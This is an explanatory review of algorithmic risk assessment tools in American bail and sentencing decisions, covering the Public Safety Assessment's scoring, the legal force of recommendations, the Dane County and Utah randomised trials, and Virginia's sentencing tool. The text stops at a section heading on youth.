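# Mandatory and advisory algorithmic predictions in judges' decisions

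## How a risk prediction reaches a judge, and what "mandatory" can mean

A risk assessment instrument is a formula or statistical model that turns facts about a defendant into a score for the chance of rearrest, reoffending or missing court. Courts use these instruments mainly when a judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial in jail or at home, and when a judge sentences a convicted defendant. They are common in the United States, where a 2019 survey found a pretrial tool in close to two-thirds of jurisdictions, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023). Most of the tools are simple. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judging, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most instruments in use rely on older statistical methods and that machine learning is rare.

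Depending on the legal system, a statute may let the judge ignore the score, require the judge to read it, or make it the starting point of the decision. In principle, a statute could also make the score binding. Most of the evidence on how much these rules change decisions, errors and racial disparities comes from American courts, and much of it concerns bail rather than sentencing.

Bail decisions depend more narrowly on risk than sentencing decisions do. At a bail hearing, the judge decides whether an arrested person may leave jail before trial and on what conditions, such as a promise to return, supervision or a sum of money. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, notes that judges do this in minutes and that the law directs them to set the lowest bail that will secure the person's appearance in court and the safety of the public. A sentencing judge chooses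 between prison and a sentence in the community, fixes its length and may add restrictions such as electronic tagging. This judge must weigh just punishment and deterrence as well as risk, and so may depart from a sound prediction in order to punish a grave crime. A bail judge who departs from one may well be making a mistake about risk.

### From a criminal record to a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used American pretrial tool, and its formula is public. The foundation now called Arnold Ventures hired two researchers, Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp, to develop it, and they finished in 2013. According to a Stanford Law School factsheet (2019), they collected 1.5 million cases, kept about 750,000, tested hundreds of possible factors and chose the nine that predicted best across jurisdictions. They found that facts staff could learn only by interviewing the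 defendant did not improve the predictions, so the PSA needs no interview and takes no account of jobs, housing or health.

The tool calculates three separate scores from the nine factors, and two of the factors have a variant that counts toward only some of the scores. The points below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supplies courts with guides and training for the tool.

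| Factor | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offense is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offense is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
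| Prior violent convictions: one or two / three or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed court in past two years: once / more often | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

For example, police might arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one earlier conviction for a nonviolent misdemeanor, and one missed hearing last year, but he has never served time. For the risk of missing court, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. A conversion table turns those 4 points into a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. For the risk of new arrest, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing, and these 7 points convert to a score of 5. For the risk of violence,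 he gets 2 points, so the PSA doesn't raise its "violence flag", which requires at least 4.

In the data that VanNostrand and Lowenkamp used, 31% of people who scored 4 for missing court missed court, and 48% of people who scored 5 for new arrest were charged with a new crime. If the man had been 23 and everything else had been the same, his new-arrest score would have dropped to 4, and 30% of people with that score were charged with a new crime.

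Court staff look up the factors in databases, and software calculates the scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forb

ids scoring by hand and merging the three scores into one. The judge usually has much other information, including the police report, the strength of the evidence, the defendant's family ties and the lawyers' arguments.

### How accurate the scores are

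Researchers usually summarize a tool's accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 puts about seven in ten such pairs in the right order.

*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments and is the source of the AUC range that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found a wider range, 0.57 to 0.75, in studies that had more than 500 participants and no tool developer among the authors. Small studies and studies by a tool's developers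 tended to report better figures.

Researchers don't agree on how to describe these AUCs in words, so the numbers are a better guide than the labels. Desmarais and colleagues call the pretrial results "good to excellent". Fazel and colleagues, looking at a largely overlapping range, call the evidence for sentencing tools poor to moderate, and they decline to grade AUCs at all because the benchmarks in use contradict each other.

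AUC also measures only how well a tool ranks defendants. A tool could rank every defendant correctly and still give each one the wrong percentage. Calibration measures how closely the predicted percentages match the actual rates. Only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues collected had checked calibration, both for a tool that predicts sexual reoffending. In one of them, the tool had predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were.

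The risk associated with a given PSA score varies by place. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research* reports that a score of 6 for new arrest corresponded to a rearrest rate of 55% in the development data and 53% in New Jersey. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), which covered only felony cases, found a rate of about 40% in two New Mexico districts. Missed hearings were more common in those districts than in the development data, with a little over half of the people with the top score missing court, compared with 40%. A judge who sees a 6 without local figures does not know which of these rates applies to the defendant.

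Violence is the hardest outcome to predict, partly because it is rare. In Harris County, Texas, the police arrested 10.2% of flagged defendants for a new violent offense, compared with 3.6% of the rest. Flagged defendants were almost three times as likely to be arrested for violence, but about nine in ten of them were not.

Desmarais and colleagues found broadly similar accuracy across racial groups, though the tools did notably worse for defendants of color in three comparisons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that when two groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect tool cannot both give a high score the same meaning in each group and make false alarms equally often in each. Validation studies mostly test whether scores have the same meaning across groups, so a tool can pass and still wrongly label people in one group as dangerous more often.

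All of these figures cover misconduct only by people whom a court released, because nobody can observe what detained people would have done otherwise. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It affects the PSA, since all 750,000 of its development cases involved someone who had left jail at some point before trial. Detained people may differ from released people with the same score, because judges detain partly on things the data do not record, such as a threat made in the courtroom. In Fulton County, Georgia, nearly 40% of the people who stayed in jail throughout had one of the two lowest scores for missing court. Some of those detentions were probably mistakes and some probably rested on good information, but researchers cannot tell which from the outcome data. A mistaken detention leaves no event to record, so it is harder to notice than a mistaken release, which can end up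 in the newspaper.

### Predictions and recommendations

A PSA score predicts how likely an outcome is. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment* states that the assessment does not recommend release, conditions or detention. The recommendation comes from a second document, usually called a Release Conditions Matrix, in which local officials match each combination of scores to a level of supervision. *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* (Skog and Lacoe, 2021) reports that the courts, the sheriff and the district attorney were among those who wrote that city's matrix. Because each matrix is local, the 21-year-old with a 4 and a 5 could go home with a reminder of his court date in one county but have to report weekly to an officer in the next.

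The cut-off score for recommending release is a policy choice. Kentucky once used its own tool, which scored defendants from 0 to 24, and a 2011 law recommended release without money bail for everyone who scored below 14. Albright points out that a cut-off of 2 would have used the same predictions but implied a far harsher policy. Statistics can't show which cut-off is right, because that depends on how many needless detentions a community will accept to prevent one crime. People who argue about whether judges should "follow the algorithm" are often arguing about the cut-off without realizing it.

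### Four degrees of legal force

Albright arranges decision systems from least to most reliant on the algorithm: no algorithm, predictions alone, predictions with recommendations, and rules that dictate the outcome. The two middle settings differ in what the judge receives. Sorting systems by what the law allows the judge to do gives a related scale, also with four degrees.

Under *optional use*, the judge can choose whether to look at the prediction and can decide freely. Kentucky judges had this arrangement before June 2011. Within 24 hours of a booking, a court officer phoned a judge to describe the defendant and the alleged offense, and they could also discuss the risk level.

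Under *mandatory consideration*, the judge must receive or consider the prediction but may still decide freely. The duty to consider it is hard to enforce because an auditor can confirm that the officer read out the risk level, but not that the judge gave it any weight.

A *presumptive default* goes further because the recommendation applies unless the judge departs from it, usually by giving a reason. A bare prediction cannot serve as a default, since a 48% chance of rearrest does not specify an action. The force of a default depends on how hard it is to depart from it. In Kentucky after June 2011, a judge needed to give only a few words over the telephone, such as "flight risk". A legislature could create a much stronger presumptive default by requiring written findings or opening each departure to appeal.

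Under a *binding rule* the score decides the outcome and no judge can change it in the individual case.

A single statute can impose more than one kind of requirement. The Kentucky law required officers and judges to discuss the risk level in every case, but it attached a recommendation only to low and moderate levels. It set a presumptive default for those defendants and imposed only mandatory consideration for high-risk defendants.

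That means "mandatory" can describe a duty on court staff to calculate a score, a duty on the judge to hear it, or a duty to give reasons for departing from a recommendation. Under all three, the judge still makes the decision. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research counted 14 states that in 2017 alone passed laws to institute or regulate pretrial assessments or to direct the development of a local tool. Such laws need not bind judges. Albright writes that humans still normally make the final decision where courts, lenders and hospitals use predictive algorithms, an arrangement writers on AI call a human in the loop, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say the same of judging. If they are right, a "mandatory" tool is usually one that the judge must consider or that sets a presumptive default, and seldom one that binds the judge. Kentucky's law fits this pattern, as does *State v. Loomis*, in which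 Wisconsin's highest court allowed a sentencing judge to use a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool, so long as the score did not decide the sentence.

### Agreement and influence

Where judges keep the final word, we can calculate the agreement rate, which is the share of their decisions that match the tool's recommendation. This rate is easy to misread as a measure of the tool's influence, because judges and tools look at much of the same information. A judge who has never heard of the PSA will also tend to release a first-time shoplifter.

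Suppose that judges without the tool would match its recommendation in 65% of cases, and that judges who see it match in 70%. The agreement rate is 70%. The influence of the tool, meaning the change in decisions that it caused, is

70% − 65% = 5 percentage points.

Even this is a net figure. Suppose judges choose between release and detention for 100 defendants, and the tool raises the number of decisions that match its recommendation from 65 to 70. It may have moved five decisions into line and changed no others. Or it may have moved 20 into line and 15 out of line, perhaps because some judges distrust it and lean the other way. A tool can also have a large effect when judges follow its recommendations only half the time, if they would otherwise have made the same choice in 30% of cases.

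Two common worries about how judges respond to numbers are automation bias and anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information should have led to a different decision. Anchoring is the tendency of a number seen first to pull a later estimate toward it, even when the number is wrong or irrelevant. A prosecutor's sentencing request can have this effect, just as a risk score can. A high rate of agreement between judges and recommendations is not evidence of either, because the recommendations may be correct. To detect automation bias, a researcher needs cases in which the recommendation was wrong and the judge had the means to see it. In bail decisions, the problem of selective labels hides the cases in which a judge followed a needlessly harsh recommendation, because the defendant stayed in jail and researchers can't observe what the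 defendant would have done if released.

To isolate the effect of a legal requirement, a study has to compare the same tool under two different legal duties. Comparing courts that have no tool with courts that must use one measures the tool and the requirement together, so it can't show whether the same scores would have had as much effect if reading them had been optional. Kentucky came close to the right comparison in 2011, when the law changed but the formula stayed the same. Albright used that change to estimate a large effect of the recommendations themselves. But two duties began on the same day, because judges had to hear the risk level and, for most defendants, had to give a reason for setting money bail.

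## Dane County, Wisconsin: a randomised trial of advice that judges could ignore

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave the judge a PSA printout in about half of all bail hearings and withheld it in the rest. The judge could follow, modify or ignore the recommendation, so the trial measures the influence of algorithmic advice that has almost no legal force. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first randomised trial in a real court of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

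A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Other staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not see which number was coming next, so they could not influence which group a defendant was in. Because every case had a PSA, the researchers also know the recommendation in the cases where the judge never saw it.

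In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defense lawyers sometimes added how long the person had lived in the area and whether they had a job or family there, and prosecutors sometimes gave more detail about the arrest or the criminal record. The printout added the three PSA scores, the age and criminal history used to calculate them, and a recommendation. Because the trial tested the printout as a whole, it can't separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the scores or of having the criminal record summarized on one page.

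The main choice at the hearing was between a signature bond and a cash bond. A defendant with a signature bond promises to return to court and pays nothing. A defendant with a cash bond must deposit the full sum, since Wisconsin has no bail bond industry to put up the money for a fee. Imai and colleagues divided cash bonds into small and large at $1,000 and left out other conditions, such as monitoring. The type of bond does not determine whether a defendant is released, because some defendants pay the cash and some with signature bonds stay in jail on another authority's hold.

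The county's recommendation table had four levels, running from a signature bond to a cash bond with maximum conditions. Imai and colleagues, in a draft from December 2020, reduced it to three rules:

- a signature bond if the scores for missing court and new arrest were both 4 or lower and there was no violence flag
- a large cash bond if there was a violence flag or if either score was 6
- a small cash bond in all other cases.

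The 21-year-old shoplifter in the previous section had scores of 4 and 5 and no flag, so under these rules the recommendation would have been a small cash bond. If he had been 23, both scores would have been 4 and the recommendation would have been a signature bond.

The published analyses cover 1,891 people, 948 whose judge saw the PSA and 943 whose judge did not. They include only each person's first hearing, and only hearings from the trial's first year. These make up around 40% of the cases enrolled, according to Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. Both teams call their results preliminary or interim.

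### What the printout changed

The table gives percentages calculated from the counts in the two papers. The agreement rates come from Ben-Michael and colleagues and the other figures from Imai and colleagues.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Small cash bond | 14.0% | 13.7% |
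| Large cash bond | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Defendant later missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent arrest | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it. Showing the judge the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the true effect is probably between about 2 and 10 points. This net increase equals a little under a fifth of the 30% of cases in which the judge departed from the recommendation without the printout.

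The printout barely changed the overall use of cash bail, even though the judge agreed with the PSA more often. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge granted one in 85% of cases without the printout and 89% with it. The printout made the judge somewhat harsher toward the first group and somewhat more lenient toward the second, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. Imai and colleagues' finding that the PSA had little overall impact on decisions is right about the totals, but some defendants probably got a different decision because of the last digit of their case number, which determined whether the judge saw the printout.

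Missed hearings and new arrests hardly changed either. One would expect this if the judge imposed cash bail about as often as before, and if the defendants who received it because of the advice behaved similarly to those who avoided it because of the advice.

### Women, men and race

Among women, 79% received a signature bond without the PSA and 84% with it. Among men, the share fell from 74% to 72%. The sample included only 400 women, so the margin of error on the change for women is nearly 8 points either way, and the data are compatible with no effect. Almost all of the rise was among non-white women, whose rate went from 79% to 92%. There were only 154 of them, and Imai and colleagues considered the number of women too small to analyze by race.

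Imai and colleagues also asked whether the printout helped the judge tell dangerous defendants from safe ones. They sorted defendants by how each would behave under different decisions. A "safe" defendant would return to court and stay out of trouble even on a signature bond. A "preventable" case would do so only with a cash bond, and a "risky" one would misbehave under either. The researchers could not observe these groups directly, so they estimated them from age, sex, race, charges and criminal record. For missing court, they estimated that 67% of defendants were safe, 13% preventable and 20% risky. For violence, they estimated that over 90% were safe.

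A helpful tool would make the judge more lenient toward safe defendants and stricter toward preventable ones. For women, the printout seemed to make the judge more lenient in every group, so it may not have helped the judge tell safe defendants from preventable ones. For men, when the outcome was violence, it seemed to make the judge stricter toward everyone except the safe group, which is closer to the tool's purpose. These changes widened the existing gap between the sexes, and for violence the widening was statistically significant outside the safe group.

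The PSA had no discernible effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions. White men got signature bonds 76% of the time without the PSA and 73% with it, while non-white men got them 71% and 70% of the time. If the judge already treated the races differently, the PSA left that difference roughly unchanged.

All the results by risk group assume that the data contain everything that affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's behavior. The judge sometimes heard about defendants' jobs and families, which are not in the data. Imai and colleagues reran the analysis with different assumptions about this missing information and got largely similar results, although the estimates for women became very uncertain.

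### Comparing the judge, the judge with the PSA and the PSA alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same trial to study which of three arrangements makes the fewest mistakes: the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, or the PSA's recommendation applied automatically. The trial did not include the third arrangement, so researchers have to infer how it would have performed from cases that a judge decided.

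The researchers judge each decision by how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or gets arrested. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. Because of the selective labels problem, the researchers can count only the false negatives.

Randomization gets around this when the comparison is between the judge alone and the judge with the PSA. Since chance decided which group a defendant fell into, the two groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is a false positive. So if the judge with the PSA correctly gives signature bonds to one more percent of defendants, that judge must also be making one percentage point fewer false positives.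 In symbols:

change in false positives = −(change in correct signature bonds)

For example, without the PSA, 52.4% of defendants got a signature bond and had no new arrest. With it, 53.1% did, so false positives fell by 0.7 points. The share who got a signature bond and were then arrested fell from 22.4% to 21.3%, so false negatives fell by 1.1 points. The total error rate therefore fell by about 1.7 points, although its initial level is unknown.

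Chance alone could easily have produced that estimate. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used updated records and adjusted for defendants' characteristics, found no significant change in errors for missed court, new arrests or new violent arrests, either overall or among men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants separately. The updated records are a reason for some caution. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the revision as slight, but 18% of defendants missed court in their data, compared with 29% in the earlier paper.

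The comparison with the PSA alone is harder, because here randomization does not supply the missing group. The method starts from the fact that when the judge and the PSA agree, replacing one with the other changes nothing. Only the disagreements matter. Among the 943 people whose judge did not see the PSA, there were 284 disagreements:

- In 195 cases the judge gave a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail. Records show how these people behaved.
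- In 89 cases the judge set cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond. Nobody can know how these people would have behaved on one.

Suppose that 50 of the 195 were arrested again. Following the PSA would have corrected 50 false negatives and created 145 false positives. For the other 89, the method uses the two extreme possibilities. If all of them would have behaved well, following the PSA would have spared them needless cash bail, and total errors would have risen by 145 − 50 − 89 = 6. If all of them would have been arrested, following the PSA would have added 89 false negatives, and total errors would have risen by 145 − 50 + 89 = 184, so the true increase is between 6 and 184.

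The second arm of the trial narrows this range. Both groups contain the same mix of people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond. If the judge in one group released more people who then behaved well, the other group must contain about as many who would behave well if released, including some whom the judge kept on cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues apply this reasoning to defendants with similar characteristics and add a margin for chance.

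They found that the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, with or without the printout. The rate of false negatives did not differ clearly. The PSA's total errors were significantly higher when the outcome was a new violent arrest, because violence is rare. In the example, perhaps 10 of the 195 people would have been arrested for a violent crime. Cash bail for all 195 would then have been unnecessary for 185 of them, and even on the most favorable assumption about the other 89 people, total errors would have risen by 86.

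The excess of false positives was especially large for non-white defendants. The result was not statistically significant for white defendants or for women when the outcome was a missed court date or a new arrest.

The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too chose cash bail more often than the judge and would have made more errors. The researchers had not trained the model on bail outcomes or given it the judge's other information, so the result is weak evidence of what a purpose-built system could do.

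### If the recommendation had been binding

Making the algorithm's recommendations binding in Dane County would have raised the share of defendants with cash bail from 25% to 36%. It would have spared 89 of the 943 defendants cash bail and imposed it on 195 others. Most of those 195 would probably have behaved well without it, and the burden would have fallen especially on non-white defendants. On this evidence, letting the judge ignore the recommendations protected people from unnecessarily harsh ones.

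Whether the judge does better than the PSA alone depends on how one weighs needless cash bail against a failed release. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how bad needless bail has to be, relative to a failed release, before the evidence clearly favors the judge. If the failure is a missed court date, needless bail has to be at least 1.63 times as bad. If the failure is an arrest for violence, 0.35 times is enough, so the evidence favors the judge even for someone who thinks such an arrest is more than twice as bad as needless bail. Below these values the evidence is inconclusive. It didn't clearly favor the PSA alone at any value they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

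The trial compared decisions, and the PSA's decisions depend on the county's table, so the results don't show that the PSA predicts worse than the judge. If the county had reserved cash bail for people with two scores of 6, the same predictions would have produced far fewer false positives and more false negatives. The PSA alone was harsher because of where the table's cut-offs lay relative to the judge's usual decisions. A county that wanted a binding rule could move the cut-offs before adopting one.

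Another problem with this way of counting errors is that it treats cash bail as correct whenever the person would have misbehaved on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have prevented it. Imai and colleagues estimate that 20% of defendants would have missed court under any of the bonds. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and accept it because accounting for both possible outcomes requires stronger assumptions.

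A sister trial in Utah shows how much the effect of a binding recommendation depends on the local table and the local judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges made the first decision about bail from written files, without a hearing. The PSA recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases, but judges who did not see the PSA granted such release in only 18%. A binding recommendation would have more than tripled the number of people released without cash bail in Utah, whereas in Dane County it would have reduced that number.

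| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without the PSA | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Agreement with the PSA | 75.5% | 48.3% |
| No cash bail, without the PSA | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| No cash bail, with the PSA | 74.4% | 23.6% |

The printout raised agreement with the PSA by about 6 percentage points in both places, although the agreement rates themselves were far apart. In Utah, the judge was harsher than the PSA in nearly all the disagreements, so the printout mostly made decisions more lenient, and release without cash bail rose by about 5 points. The sample is large enough that chance is very unlikely to explain this rise. The Utah judges still set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 46% of all cases. The printout removed about one in ten of their disagreements with the PSA, a smaller share than for the Dane County judge.

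### How much weight the null result can bear

The Dane County trial found no overall effect, which could mean that the printout does nothing or that the trial was too small to detect its effect. With fewer than 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the rate of cash bail is about 4 percentage points either way. The trial can rule out a change of 10 points, but it was too small to distinguish a change of 3 points from none. In a busy court, a 3-point change would affect many people.

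The uncertainty about errors is larger. A rough calculation from the raw counts for new arrests gives a margin of about 7 points around the estimated fall of 1.7 points, although Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise. Their adjustments would narrow that margin somewhat. The trial provides no evidence that the PSA improved the judge's decisions, but it doesn't rule out a moderate improvement. Results from all 30 months should be more informative because they would cover more than twice as many cases.

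Only one judge took part in the trial, as Raji and Liu (2025) note in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. The trial can therefore estimate how this judge responded to the printout, but not how much judges vary, and more cases from the same court would not fix this. Another judge might almost always follow the recommendation, or ignore it entirely.

Raji and Liu's main objection concerns the way the trial alternated between showing the PSA and withholding it. The analysis assumes that the judge's decision in one case does not depend on whether the judge saw a printout in other cases. But people like to be consistent. A judge who gets the PSA only half the time may stick to a routine that works without it, and might pay it more attention if it arrived every time. In their simplest model, the probability that the judge follows a recommendation that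 they would otherwise have rejected is

J = b + a × (share of past cases with a printout)

where b is the judge's basic willingness to follow the PSA and a is how much that willingness grows with exposure. In a trial that shows the printout in half of cases, J settles at b + a/2. Under a policy of showing it every time, J would be b + a. If ρ is the average gap between the recommended decision and the judge's usual one, the trial understates the effect of the full policy by aρ/2.

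The trial could also overstate the effect if a judge grows tired of high-risk warnings and starts to discount them, because showing the PSA in every case would produce more warnings and more fatigue. Raji and Liu model this possibility too, along with a judge who loses trust in the PSA after seeing it make mistakes.

They tested their models by simulation on the Dane County data. Changing how the printouts were distributed among simulated judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulations assume that judges behave as the models describe, so they show how far off the estimate could be in that case, but they aren't evidence that the Dane County judge behaved that way. Support for the assumptions comes from psychology and other fields, such as medicine, where doctors can stop responding to frequent false alarms.

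Imai and colleagues had tested for this kind of spillover between cases and found no sign of it. Raji and Liu reply, correctly, that the test could not have detected the problem, because it reshuffles the order of the cases and the judge still sees the PSA half the time in any order. They propose a better design that also randomizes judges, so that some always see the PSA and others never do, but this requires many judges. The Utah trial does not solve the problem either, since it randomized defendants and the same judges decided cases with and without the PSA.

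Most of the information the PSA uses is in the criminal record, so a judge who sees hundreds of printouts could learn roughly what the PSA would recommend and apply that knowledge in cases without a printout. Decisions in the two groups would then be more alike, and the trial would understate the tool's influence.

The trial did not vary the judge's legal duty, so the 6-point shift does not show what would happen if the judge had to give written reasons for each departure from the advice.

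### Before-and-after studies

Most courts that adopt a risk assessment tool do so for everyone at once, so researchers can only compare decisions before and after. Suppose a county starts using a tool and the share of defendants held in jail before trial falls from 40% to 30% over the next year. Researchers could not tell from that comparison alone whether the tool caused the fall or something else did.

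Such comparisons are hard to interpret because a court seldom changes only one thing at a time. A county that adopts a risk tool may also be under pressure to reduce its jail population, or may hire more defense lawyers in the same year, and any of these could cause a fall in detention.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who draw heavily on a 2024 systematic review by Lawson and colleagues, conclude that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A 6-point shift in agreement, in two courts where judges could ignore the advice, is consistent with that conclusion, but neither trial provides direct evidence about sentencing.

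## Virginia: a sentencing recommendation that judges may decline

Since July 2002, courts throughout Virginia have attached a risk score to the sentencing guidelines for drug, theft and fraud cases. If the score is low, the guidelines recommend keeping the defendant out of prison or jail, but the judge can decline without giving a reason. Researchers have compared tens of thousands of sentences from before and after the change. These comparisons provide direct evidence about sentencing, which the Wisconsin and Utah bail trials could not.

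Virginia's risk assessment tool began as a way to save prison beds. In 1994 the legislature abolished parole, required people to serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To offset the cost, it told a new body, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, to find the 25% of nonviolent offenders bound for jail or prison who posed the lowest risk, so that judges could punish them in other ways. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) describes Virginia as the first state to make risk assessment a formal part of sentencing.

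### How the recommendation reaches the judge

The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders and built a points scale to predict whether a person would be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. The scale covers the type of offense, any additional offenses, age, sex and criminal record. Until it was revised in 2013, it also gave points for employment and marital status. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier incarcerations added 9.

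The tool scores only defendants who are convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud offense, have no past or present violent conviction, and have a guidelines recommendation of jail or prison. It excludes people who sold large quantities of cocaine and people whose offense carries a mandatory term. Defendants who score below the cut-off get a recommendation of diversion. If the guidelines recommend prison (more than 12 months), diversion means probation or a shorter stay in a local jail. If they recommend jail, it means probation or another punishment in the community.

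A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the guidelines worksheets after conviction and passes them to the judge. The cover sheet shows the recommended range of sentences and, just below it, a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which the officer ticks if the score is low enough. The judge can find the score on a later page, but the worksheets don't give the probability of reoffending.

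A Virginia judge may sentence outside the guidelines but must then explain why in writing, for example when giving probation to a defendant whose diversion box is blank. Ticking the box adds diversion to the sentences that count as following the guidelines, but the original range stays in force. A judge who sends a low-risk defendant to prison for the recommended term is therefore following the guidelines and need not explain. Garrett and Monahan confirm that refusing to divert is not a departure, and they quote a training slide for new judges that calls compliance with the recommendation "discretionary". Defendants cannot appeal on the ground that a judge failed to follow the guidelines.

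Virginia's rule is therefore weaker than a presumptive default and closest to mandatory consideration, with a recommendation attached. The score was required, but in the early years only about 70% of defendants who appeared eligible had one. Some of the others were probably ineligible for reasons missing from the data, but commission staff told Stevenson and Doleac that officers were less likely to complete the form when the prosecutor and defense had already agreed on a sentence. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, so figures on judges' use of the tool also reflect bargains that prosecutors struck and judges approved.

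### What the scores changed

To measure the tool's influence, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who scored just above and just below the cut-off. Their predicted risks are almost the same, but only those below it are recommended for an alternative to jail or prison. Age, race and criminal record did not change abruptly at the cut-off, which suggests that officers weren't adjusting scores to get the result they wanted. Defendants just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

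Judges diverted 44% of defendants with a tick and 16% of those without one, but much of that 28-point gap would probably have existed without the tool.

The comparison at the cut-off provides little evidence about defendants far from it. To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac used 77,065 felony cases sentenced between mid-1999 and mid-2004. They compared the change in sentences for defendants who became eligible for a score with the change for those who did not. If something else had made Virginia's courts harsher in 2002, it should have affected both groups. This design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it still assumes that sentences for the two groups would have followed the same trend without the tool, as they had in the preceding years.

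Diversion did not increase. The estimated effect on the chance of incarceration was 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.6, making it far more precise than any estimate from Dane County. The simple totals in an earlier report by Stevenson and Doleac (2018) also show no increase, with 34% of eligible defendants diverted before the statewide launch and 33% after it. In the same report, the median judge diverted only about 40% of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

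The tool had shifted punishment from some defendants to others. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The legislature had intended only the reductions. Legally, a blank box left the guidelines unchanged, but judges seem to have treated it as a warning. Changes in opposite directions had nearly cancelled out in Dane County too.

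Virginia adopted a separate tool for sex offenses in 2001. A high score raises the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score leaves the range unchanged. Yet after the tool was adopted, sentences for rape fell by about 24% relative to other crimes. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover for a lenient sentence, because they could point to it if the person offended again. Several judges suggested this in interviews. The estimate is imprecise because rape cases are few, and its margin of error runs from a fall of a few percent to one of more than 40%.

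If judges were now imprisoning riskier people and sparing safer ones, reoffending should have fallen. In their main analysis, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the share of eligible defendants with a new felony conviction within three years rose by 1 percentage point, from about 16%. They repeated the analysis with different time periods and with new charges in place of convictions, and few of the results were distinguishable from zero. The most favorable results suggested fewer new charges after five or seven years, but sentences were also about 4% longer in that part of the data, so the extra time in custody could explain the difference.

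The tool's influence also faded. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of low-risk defendants who received diversion fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Judges may have tried the tool and found it unhelpful, or they may have stopped noticing it once the training sessions ended. These results come from the 2019 working paper. The abstract of the final article, published under the same title (Stevenson and Doleac 2024), likewise reports that judges responded to the tool but that there was no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

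### Youth as a sign of danger and a reason for mercy

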